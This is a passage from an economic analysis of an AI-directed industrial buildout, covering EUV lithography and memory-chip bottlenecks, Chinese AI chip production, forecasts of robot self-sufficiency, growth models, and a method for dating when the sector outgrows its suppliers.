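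The NASA group noted that the world economy can make all its essential parts as long as people run it. The speed of a worldwide buildout would therefore depend on how quickly each specialized supplier could expand and how much of the work still needed people. The group did not know how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

### One maker of lithography machines

Advanced chips are a difficult case because their production depends on how fast a specialized supplier can expand. Chip factories use lithography machines to print circuits onto silicon wafers with light. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes EUV machines. In a March 2026 interview, Patel predicted that these machines would become the main limit on AI computing by 2028 or 2029.

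He calculates that the chips for a one-gigawatt data centre require about 2 million EUV exposures. A machine that exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time makes roughly 590,000 exposures a year, so making the chips in a year takes about three and a half machines. Those machines cost about $1.2 billion, or 2.4% of the roughly $50 billion cost of the data centre, but a shortage of them can hold up the whole project.

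Patel estimated that fabs already had 250 to 300 EUV machines and that ASML could make about 70 a year, rising to just over 100 by 2030. The total would then reach about 700, growing roughly 20% a year. Doubling today's total in one year would take about four times ASML's present output.

Each machine produces light by firing a laser at droplets of tin, then directs the light with about 18 almost perfect mirrors. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors. Probably fewer than a thousand people there do this work, and their skills take a long time to learn. ASML assembles and tests each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and rebuilds it there over many months. The fab takes two to three years to build.

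Patel thinks caution also slows expansion, because companies in the supply chain remember earlier slumps and plan for less demand than AI companies predict. ASML's later plans support him. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* that the company intended to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028. If EUV output rose at the same rate, ASML would make about 118 EUV machines in 2028, more than Patel expected for 2030. In October 2026 its chief executive said that even these increases would not fully meet demand and that ASML was looking for ways to add more capacity, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026).

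A new fab also needs skills that nobody has fully written down. A Samsung engineer explains in *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* that chipmaking has thousands of steps that interact in ways nobody fully understands. A change at step 50 might cause defects at step 350, so engineers have to process real wafers, look for defects, adjust the machines and try again. One run can take months, and the most advanced fabs have usually needed a year or two of this work.

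### China's AI chips without the best foreign equipment

American export controls stop China from buying EUV machines and the best memory chips. Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, is an example of how losing such suppliers affects a large industrial country. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for 2026.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
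| Combined computing power, measured in Nvidia H100 chips | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak calculations per second, Ascend 950 and B300 chips | 2,000 trillion | 13,500 trillion |

Huawei's total computing power is less than 4% of Nvidia's. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

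SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, uses older lithography machines that have to expose some layers several times. It fits about half as many transistors into the same area as Nvidia's manufacturer does, and more of its chips are defective. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* cites a report that only about 20% of the largest chips SMIC makes for Cambricon, another Chinese designer, meet their specifications.

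Huawei's most urgent shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data to the processor. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that the chipmaker SMIC can process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, three times the number needed to meet the report's baseline forecast for Huawei's AI chips. Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's production shows how the company copes with the memory shortage.

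| Memory used | Huawei AI chips, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled | 510,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory, Chinese | 240,000 |

The stockpile will probably run out in 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's computing output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. In September 2026, Huawei moved up the training version of its next chip by nine months but admitted that it could not make enough to meet demand (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

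The gap with Nvidia is an imprecise measure of how far the export controls have set China back. Nvidia was already ahead, and it buys from the best suppliers in the world. China is not fully cut off either, since many of SMIC's older lithography machines came from abroad. Still, China has strong reasons to replace ASML's EUV machines, and Epoch AI does not expect it to succeed until after 2030.

A supplier can grow much faster when it already has related factories. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, was using about 5,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025 and is forecast to use 100,000 by the end of 2028. This twentyfold rise is possible partly because CXMT can switch production from ordinary memory.

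A worldwide buildout would still include ASML, so it would avoid China's problem unless it split into rival blocs. In that case, each bloc would have to replace the suppliers it had lost before it could expand as fast as a united world could.

### Whether chips would limit an automated economy

The Samsung engineer thinks AI would do little to speed up chip production in the next two or three years. The engineer estimates that the output of advanced chips would grow by 17–18% a year instead of 14% if AI systems could do all office work at ten times human speed and capable humanoid robots were available. Robots would add little because fabs are already automated apart from maintenance and repair, and colleges can train technicians in months or a couple of years. Test runs, concrete and the assembly of EUV machines would still take time.

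The engineer calls this estimate a guess, and ASML's plans suggest that it is too low. Raising EUV output by 30% in both 2027 and 2028 would increase the number of machines in use by about 25% a year, in response to customer demand alone. But a fab can make chips faster only if its other equipment keeps up.

Binder thinks more investment could overcome a shortage of chips. But EUV machines are already cheap compared with the data centres that depend on them, and extra money cannot immediately produce more people who know how to make the machines' mirrors. The money could pay Zeiss to train those people and ASML to build ahead of demand. As with mines, companies would have to build far ahead. If a fab takes three years to build and demand doubles every year, they would have to build for eight times present output.

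The number of AI workers that new chips could add depends on how much computing each worker needs. At Binder's figure of 130 people per $425,000 server, a $50 billion data centre would do the work of about 15 million people. Patel estimates that 700 EUV machines could supply 200 such data centres a year if all the chips went to AI. That would add the equivalent of 3 billion workers a year, nearly as many as the whole human workforce. If matching a person takes 100 times as much computing, the top of Binder's range, the same chips would add only about 30 million a year.

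If the higher figure is right, chips would not slow the early years of a buildout. They could still slow later years, because an economy that doubles every year needs twice as many new AI workers each year as the year before, while a stock of EUV machines growing by 25% a year takes about three years to double. More efficient AI software could make up the difference for a time.

Fabs could also make AI chips with older equipment, as China does. Patel thinks this might happen if the shortage became severe enough, but expects such chips to perform worse than their calculation speed suggests. An AI model would have to run across more of them, and moving data between chips takes time and power. Many of the chips in motors and power supplies don't need EUV, so a shortage of EUV machines would limit the number of AI workers more than the number of simple machines.

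### Cotra and Lee on industry without people

ASML, Zeiss and their suppliers all depend on human workers. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, has proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone, meaning that AI systems, with their robots, mines, fabs and power plants, could keep making more copies of themselves after every human had died. In January 2026 she thought this might be possible within five years and was more likely than not within ten.

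Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10–20%. The two explain their reasons in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*.

Lee doubts robot hands are close to good enough. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just the right amount of force. Picking something up without crushing it is harder for a robot than dancing. Cotra thinks software limits robots more than their bodies do, as it did with self-driving cars, so better AI could make existing designs much more useful. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most tasks if engineers redesigned other machines to suit them, perhaps with bigger knobs.

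He also worries about repairs. He imagines a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because its elbow motor wears out. If each week of a robot's work required one day of repairs by another robot, a seventh of all robot labour would go to repairs. If the repairs took a week, no labour would be left for anything else.

Lee expects going from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots to take 10 to 20 years. He points to the company Starship, whose delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere six years ago but are still uncommon. Cotra puts more weight on production trends. If factories made 10,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled their output every year, they would have made 10 million in about ten years and 100 million in a little over 13. Her ten-year forecast therefore requires either faster growth or an industrial base that can run on millions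 of robots rather than hundreds of millions. She also thinks AI might bypass robots by inventing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, though Lee thinks this could take decades.

They also disagree about unwritten skills. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan know how to handle particular machines and faults. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI systems on much of this work before then, because automating it is profitable. She also expects AI to become much better at learning unfamiliar tasks by trial and error. People can lose a lot when they learn this way, as China's Tangshan steelworks did with a Soviet furnace but no Soviet training.

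Lee expects many jobs to be only partly automated, because it is often cheaper to have a simple robot do 95–99% of a task and pay a person to load or repair it than to build a humanoid robot that can do everything. Those people would have to be where the work is, such as at a particular mine in Chile. Cotra suggests that AI could eventually manage with a few thousand unskilled people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions.

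Fast growth does not require full self-sufficiency. By Binder's arithmetic, output could still double almost seven times if people had to do 1% of the work. Instructions through an earpiece would make those jobs easier to learn, though people would still have to move to where the jobs were. A rapid buildout therefore need not wait the 50 years in Lee's forecast. His doubts about hands and repairs matter more, because they also apply to the other 99% of the work.

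Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. She would like researchers to map which tasks in chipmaking, power generation and the rest of the supply chain still need people, and to track how many people are needed over time.

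## Finding when an AI-directed sector stops being small

An AI-directed buildout would begin inside the human economy. Davidson and Hadshar (*The Industrial Explosion*, 2025) expect AI systems to start by directing human workers, and argue that this stage alone could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would take over the factories later. While the new sector was small, it could rely on the human economy much as South Korea relied on the rest of the world, ordering machines from human-run firms, borrowing people's savings and selling to ordinary customers. The catch-up comparison may therefore fit the early years of a buildout and fail later.

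An AI-directed sector could outgrow its lenders, chip suppliers and power companies at different times, so each needs its own date for when the sector stops being small.

### Outgrowing the lenders

Binder's simplest model of the transition has an existing economy with constant output Y, which invests a fixed share f of that output in a fully automated sector. The sector reinvests everything it produces beyond what production uses up, so its capital K grows at the von Neumann growth rate g, plus whatever outsiders put in:

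yearly increase in K = g × K + f × Y

Starting from nothing, its capital after t years is

K = (f × Y/g) × (e^(g × t) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the new sector produces as much as the old economy. If that requires capital worth k years of the old economy's output, it takes

t = ln(1 + g × k/f)/g

years. Take a growth rate of 0.6, close to the emergency rate after construction delays, and a k of 3, roughly the American ratio of capital to output. Investing 13% of GDP then doubles output in 4.5 years and investing 0.1% doubles it in 12.5, in line with Binder's rounded results of about five years and twelve. Cutting the investment to less than a hundredth costs only eight years because the sector doubles every 14 months, and seven doublings make up the difference.

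The 13% is what Americans spend on buildings, equipment and housing. It is an upper limit, since much of that spending replaces worn-out assets, and the old economy would shrink without it. A k of 3 is too high. A sector that grows at 0.6 a year by reinvesting its own output must produce at least 0.6 a year for each unit of capital, so it would match the old economy's output with capital worth no more than 1.7 years of GDP. Using 1.7 for k shortens the two times to 3.6 and 11.5 years, though much of the new output would be machinery rather than houses or medical care.

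The next table uses the original settings but stops the outside investment early.

| Share of GDP invested | Years to double if investment continues | If it stops after two years | If it stops after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| 1% | 8.7 | 9.3 | 10.0 |
| 0.1% | 12.5 | 13.1 | 13.8 |

Losing every outside investor after one year delays the doubling by little more than a year. In the model, the sector's own output pays for a share 1 − e^(−g × t) of its current investment, which is 45% after one year, 70% after two and 95% after five. The share passes half after 1.2 years, regardless of how much outsiders invest. At a growth rate of 10% a year, reaching half would take seven years, and South Korea needed foreign money for longer than that.

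The table assumes that from the first day the sector can make everything it needs. A sector that bought 2% of its parts from outside could keep growing without its lenders, but not without the makers of those parts. The model also has only one kind of capital, so it cannot show a shortage of any particular machine.

### Outgrowing the machine makers and power stations

Binder's fuller model divides the American economy into 71 industries. A planner decides how much to invest in each, while household consumption and existing trade continue as they are today. Over a long enough period, the fastest plan is nearly the same whether the final goal is electricity or shoes. The planner shifts towards the mix of industries that grows fastest, stays with it, and switches to the final goal near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because drivers on a long journey also save time by detouring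 to a motorway.

Machinery and metal production double within months. Utilities, which are mainly electricity, take the longest to double of the industries that matter most for growth. The table gives the years until their output reaches each level.

| Utilities output | Free labour, today's use of equipment | Robots and computers, today's use | Robots and computers, plants running around the clock |
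|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.1 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 5.8 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 |

In the middle column, the first doubling takes 4.3 years, the second 1.9 and the third 1.5. The first is slow mainly because today's mix of output is far from the one that grows fastest. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that primary metals' share of output would have to rise 11-fold to reach that mix, and machinery's share by even more. Until then, there are too few machine shops to equip new power stations, so reinvesting more than about 70% of output doesn't speed up the first doubling.

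Taking apart existing buildings and equipment wouldn't help much either. Most of America's roughly $50 trillion of them is in homes, offices, shops and hospitals, and people are using most of it. Even if the planner could recover an unrealistically large share of its value, the first doubling would come only a few months sooner.

These limits fade as the mix changes, but construction still takes time and each unit of electricity still requires a large amount of equipment. The next table combines construction delays with limits on saving, for plants running around the clock.

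| Largest share of GDP invested | Average delay before new capital works | First doubling, years | Second doubling, further years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | none | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 50% | half a year | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| 50% | one year | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| 30% | none | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| 30% | half a year | 5.3 | 3.2 |

Electricity output in the early years grows about as fast as it did during catch-up growth. Doubling for the first time in 4.3 years requires growth of about 17% a year. South Korea's electricity output grew by 20% a year in 1963–75, and the Soviet Union's by 21% in 1928–40. The second doubling, in 1.9 years, would need growth of 44% a year, and neither country came near that rate for that long. South Korea also had the advantage of ordering its generators from abroad.

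The model probably makes the start look too easy, because it assumes that every job is already automated and that a planner foresees the whole expansion. Real investors might wait, and the first robot building crews would make mistakes. However, an economy close to full automation would probably have many more machine shops than today's, which would make the start easier. In either case, Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors outbid other buyers for machinery and building workers. He thinks more people might work in factories during the boom.

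### What the AI industry buys now

Something similar is already happening in the market for memory chips. People still plan and build most data centres, so the AI industry of 2026 is not an AI-directed buildout. But such a buildout would need the same chips and power stations, so the industry's purchases are the best available guide to which suppliers the buildout would outgrow first.

Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) puts AI investment in 2026 at 0.9% of world GDP and 1.8% of American GDP. It counts most of large technology companies' spending above its 2022 level as AI spending. This is a rough assumption, but two other methods, based on company profits and on trade and investment data, gave similar totals. The world invests a little over a quarter of its output, so AI receives roughly 3% of all investment. Goldman Sachs forecasts that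 AI investment will reach 1.4% of world GDP by 2028, still below the 2–5% at which earlier technology booms peaked.

The sector's growth is more striking than its size. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Without AI, American companies' spending on equipment would have been shrinking, according to a calculation by the research firm Pantheon reported in *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative* (Edwards, 2026).

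The industry's share of particular markets varies enormously.

| Market | Buyer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All investment worldwide | AI industry, 2026 | about 3% |
| Electricity | all data centres, 2024 | about 1.5% |
| Most advanced logic chips | four largest AI chip designers, 2025 | about 12% |
| Memory chips | all data centres, 2026 | about 70% |
| High-bandwidth memory | four largest AI chip designers, 2025 | over 90% |
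| Advanced chip packaging | four largest AI chip designers, 2025 | over 90% |

The three 2025 figures come from Epoch AI, and the memory share is a projection from CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*. The electricity figure is a rounded industry estimate that includes data centres not used for AI.

The two largest shares are the least surprising, because manufacturers make high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging mostly for AI chips. The 70% share of memory chips matters more, because cars, phones and medical equipment also use them.

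Spending figures give a similar result. Nine large cloud companies will invest $957 billion in 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, and memory will take 47% of such companies' investment, according to TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), which implies about $450 billion spent on memory. 정's *AI 붐에 메모리 '질주'⋯반도체 매출 절반 넘었다* (2026), a Korean news report, cites a forecast of $1.5 trillion for all chip sales and puts memory at 50–55% of them, or $750–825 billion. The nine companies would therefore buy 55–60% of the world's memory by value, and the share for all data centres would be higher because other companies own some of them.

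#### How prices responded

In the third quarter of 2026, revenue from DRAM, the main working memory in computers, was 369% higher than a year earlier, although manufacturers shipped only about 4% more of it (TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*). The average price must therefore have risen about 4.5-fold. Copper prices took eleven years to rise by a similar factor during China's boom. The price of one common memory chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026.

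These figures imply a supply elasticity of about 0.03, meaning that a 1% rise in price brought a 0.03% rise in output. Changes in the mix of products make that estimate imprecise, but it is clearly lower than the 0.1 used earlier to illustrate the first year or two of a mining boom. As in mining, output responds slowly because new capacity takes years to add. Deloitte notes that building a memory plant and bringing it up to full production often takes three to five years.

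Other buyers had to make do with less. Phone and PC shipments fell by about 20%, and Samsung's phone division lost money in the same quarter that the company made a record profit. CSIS reports that in June 2026 American carmakers, retailers and makers of medical devices asked their government to act on the shortage. Buyers have also started to sign contracts of three to five years, as Han (2026) describes in *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*. These contracts could give manufacturers the confidence to expand, as Japanese steelmakers once did for Australian mines.

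Unlike a small open economy, the AI industry also causes shortages that raise the prices it pays. If memory cost four times as much in 2026 as in 2025, the cloud companies' equipment would have cost about 35% less at the old memory price, because memory makes up 47% of their spending. Their investment rose 106% in dollars, but on this assumption they got only about a third more equipment.

#### Power equipment

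Electricity is at an earlier stage. Data centres could reach about 3% of world use by 2030, which should leave plenty for everyone else. The equipment for generating and delivering electricity is much scarcer. According to rounded industry figures for 2025, some buyers of large gas turbines faced waits of five years or more, and large transformers took two to three years to arrive and cost about 75% more than in 2019.

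AI is only one cause of these waits, since power companies were also replacing old equipment and connecting wind and solar farms. The waits are therefore weak evidence of AI's share of the market, but they do show that a buyer whose share is still modest can face a shortage if manufacturers' order books are already full.

More spending can no longer solve every such problem. Data-centre spending now rivals investment in energy, according to a study by the research firm Rystad (Axios, 2026). Yet in October 2026 Microsoft lowered its planned investment for the year by $5 billion, to $170 billion, because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, Fitzgerald reports.

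### If one country or bloc expands

A single country would keep an outside economy for longer than the world would. The United States depends heavily on other economies, through which about 58% of its AI investment flows, according to CommBank's *AI investment surge set to lift global economic growth and reshape trade* (2026). A country that produces 25% of world output has an outside economy three times its own size. Once its share reaches 75%, the outside economy is only a third of its size and can no longer supply much of what it needs.

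Tom Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) examines whether a country could get that far, though he treats its conclusions as tentative. In his basic model, growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, because more output pays for more AI workers, who produce still more output. A larger economy therefore keeps increasing its lead over a smaller one.

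In this model, countries that trade with each other grow as a single economy, and larger economies grow faster, so a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the others without trading with them. Suppose the United States, with 25% of world output, expands alone while the other countries trade with each other. The United States grows 2% a year at first and the others grow 6%, because their combined economy is three times as large. After about eight years, the others have doubled their output and the United States has grown by a fifth, so its share has fallen to 17%. If the United States instead formed a bloc with 60% of world output, the bloc would grow 4.8% a year at first and the rest 3.2%, and the bloc's share would rise to about 65% over the same period.

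Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar advance would raise the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

The 50% threshold depends on growth that accelerates with size. In Binder's calculation, technology stays fixed and an economy grows at the same rate at any size, so a head start or a higher saving rate matters more. If a country with 25% of world output doubled its output every year for two years before anyone else began, it would have 57%. If the others then started doubling every year too, its share would stay at 57%.

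Neither calculation includes the parts that the leader cannot make. Davidson accepts that any country producing advanced chips alone would at first suffer a severe loss of output. He imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third, which leaves the leader with more than half of world output and still able to pull ahead. The threefold loss is only illustrative, and the recovery time would be hard to predict. He considers it more likely that the leader would separate gradually, learning to make one import after another while its economy keeps growing.

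Davidson finds a different objection more convincing. Other countries could copy the leader's technology, as Japan and China did, and the leader's own companies would want to help them. Most of the world's factories, machines and industrial workers are outside the United States. American AI companies would earn the most by hiring out their systems to direct, say, German workers in German factories, and the first robots might then come from Germany. He concludes that a leader would probably outgrow the world only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop its companies from hiring out their systems abroad.

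If he is right, a buildout in one country is likely to spread to the countries that supply it. South Korea's suppliers in Japan and the United States could fill its orders partly because they were not trying to grow as fast. German factories building robots for their own use would have less reason to sell machine tools abroad, so the leading country could lose much of its outside economy well before it made up half of the world economy.

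### Dating the crossover

Suppose the sector uses a share s of some input, its use grows at a rate u and total supply grows at a rate h. In the next year the sector takes an extra s × u of the market, while supply expands by h. Everyone else's use must fall if

s × u ÷ h is greater than 1

This is a reasonable definition of the crossover, because from then on the sector can grow only by taking supplies from other buyers or by making supply grow faster. If the ratio is still below 1, the number of years left is

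ln(h/(s × u)) ÷ ln((1 + u)/(1 + h))

The table applies the formula to two cases, one where the sector's purchases grow 30% a year and one where they double every year. It uses recent growth of about 3.5% a year for electricity and the Samsung engineer's 14% for advanced chips. The last row is a made-up example of a material the sector hardly uses yet.

| Input | Sector's share now | Growth of supply | Years left at 30% growth | Years left if use doubles yearly |
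|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory chips | 70% | 4% | already passed | already passed |
| Advanced logic chips | 12% | 14% | 10 | 0.3 |
| Electricity | 1.5% | 3.5% | 9 | 1.3 |
| Material hardly used yet | 0.1% | 3% | 20 | 5 |

The date when the sector stops being small depends much more on how fast it grows than on how large it is now. At 30% growth a year, the electricity market would remain normal for most of a decade. If the sector's electricity use doubled every year, that date would come before a large power station started today could be finished.

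After the crossover, the sector can keep growing for a while by taking inputs from other users. It uses 12% of advanced logic chips, so it could in principle use about eight times as many. Taking all the memory chips that now go into phones, cars and other products would give it only 43% more memory. Once the sector has taken all it can of an input, its use of that input grows only as fast as total supply.

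A full assessment of a buildout could proceed as follows:

1. List the inputs in physical units, including what the sector's suppliers use on its behalf. An input-output table can trace these indirect purchases, such as the copper inside a transformer.
2. For each input, measure the sector's share, the growth of its use and the growth of supply from plants already under construction.
3. Calculate the ratio and, if it is below 1, the years left.
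4. Compare those years with the time it takes to build new capacity. If the crossover comes first, ordering new plants today will not prevent a shortage.
5. Repeat the calculation as plants open, because the ratio can fall back below 1. If memory output began to grow by 30% a year while data centres' use grew by 35%, the ratio would drop to about 0.8 and other buyers could have more again.

An input with an early date may matter less than one with a later date if the sector can substitute for it. A missing chip can stop a data centre, but robots could use older chips, and a builder who cannot get copper cable can often use aluminium. Planners would have to ask engineers how much of each input the sector could do without.

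Some signs that an AI-directed sector has stopped being small appear in ordinary market data. Prices rise several-fold while shipments barely change, waiting times lengthen, and buyers sign contracts for plants that do not yet exist. Other industries start to buy less even though demand for their own products has not fallen. Companies miss their investment plans because deliveries are late, not because they lack money. The memory market already shows most of these signs. Power equipment also has long waiting times, but there is no clear evidence that AI is the main cause.

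Finance and labour need different evidence. Google, Meta and the other large cloud companies still earn much of their income from advertising, online shopping and software for human customers, so the outside economy is paying for a large part of the expansion. That would change if most of the sector's income came from selling machines, computing and energy to other AI-directed firms.

*Explosive growth from substitution* treats independence from human labour as the decisive question, and notes that workers' share of income has not fallen much in the 2020s. That share could stay high even after robots had taken over the mines and machine shops, because nurses, teachers and many others would still earn wages. A better test is how many people the sector and its suppliers employ for each new factory or power station. If output keeps doubling while that workforce stays the same size, the sector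 is no longer drawing more labour from the human economy.
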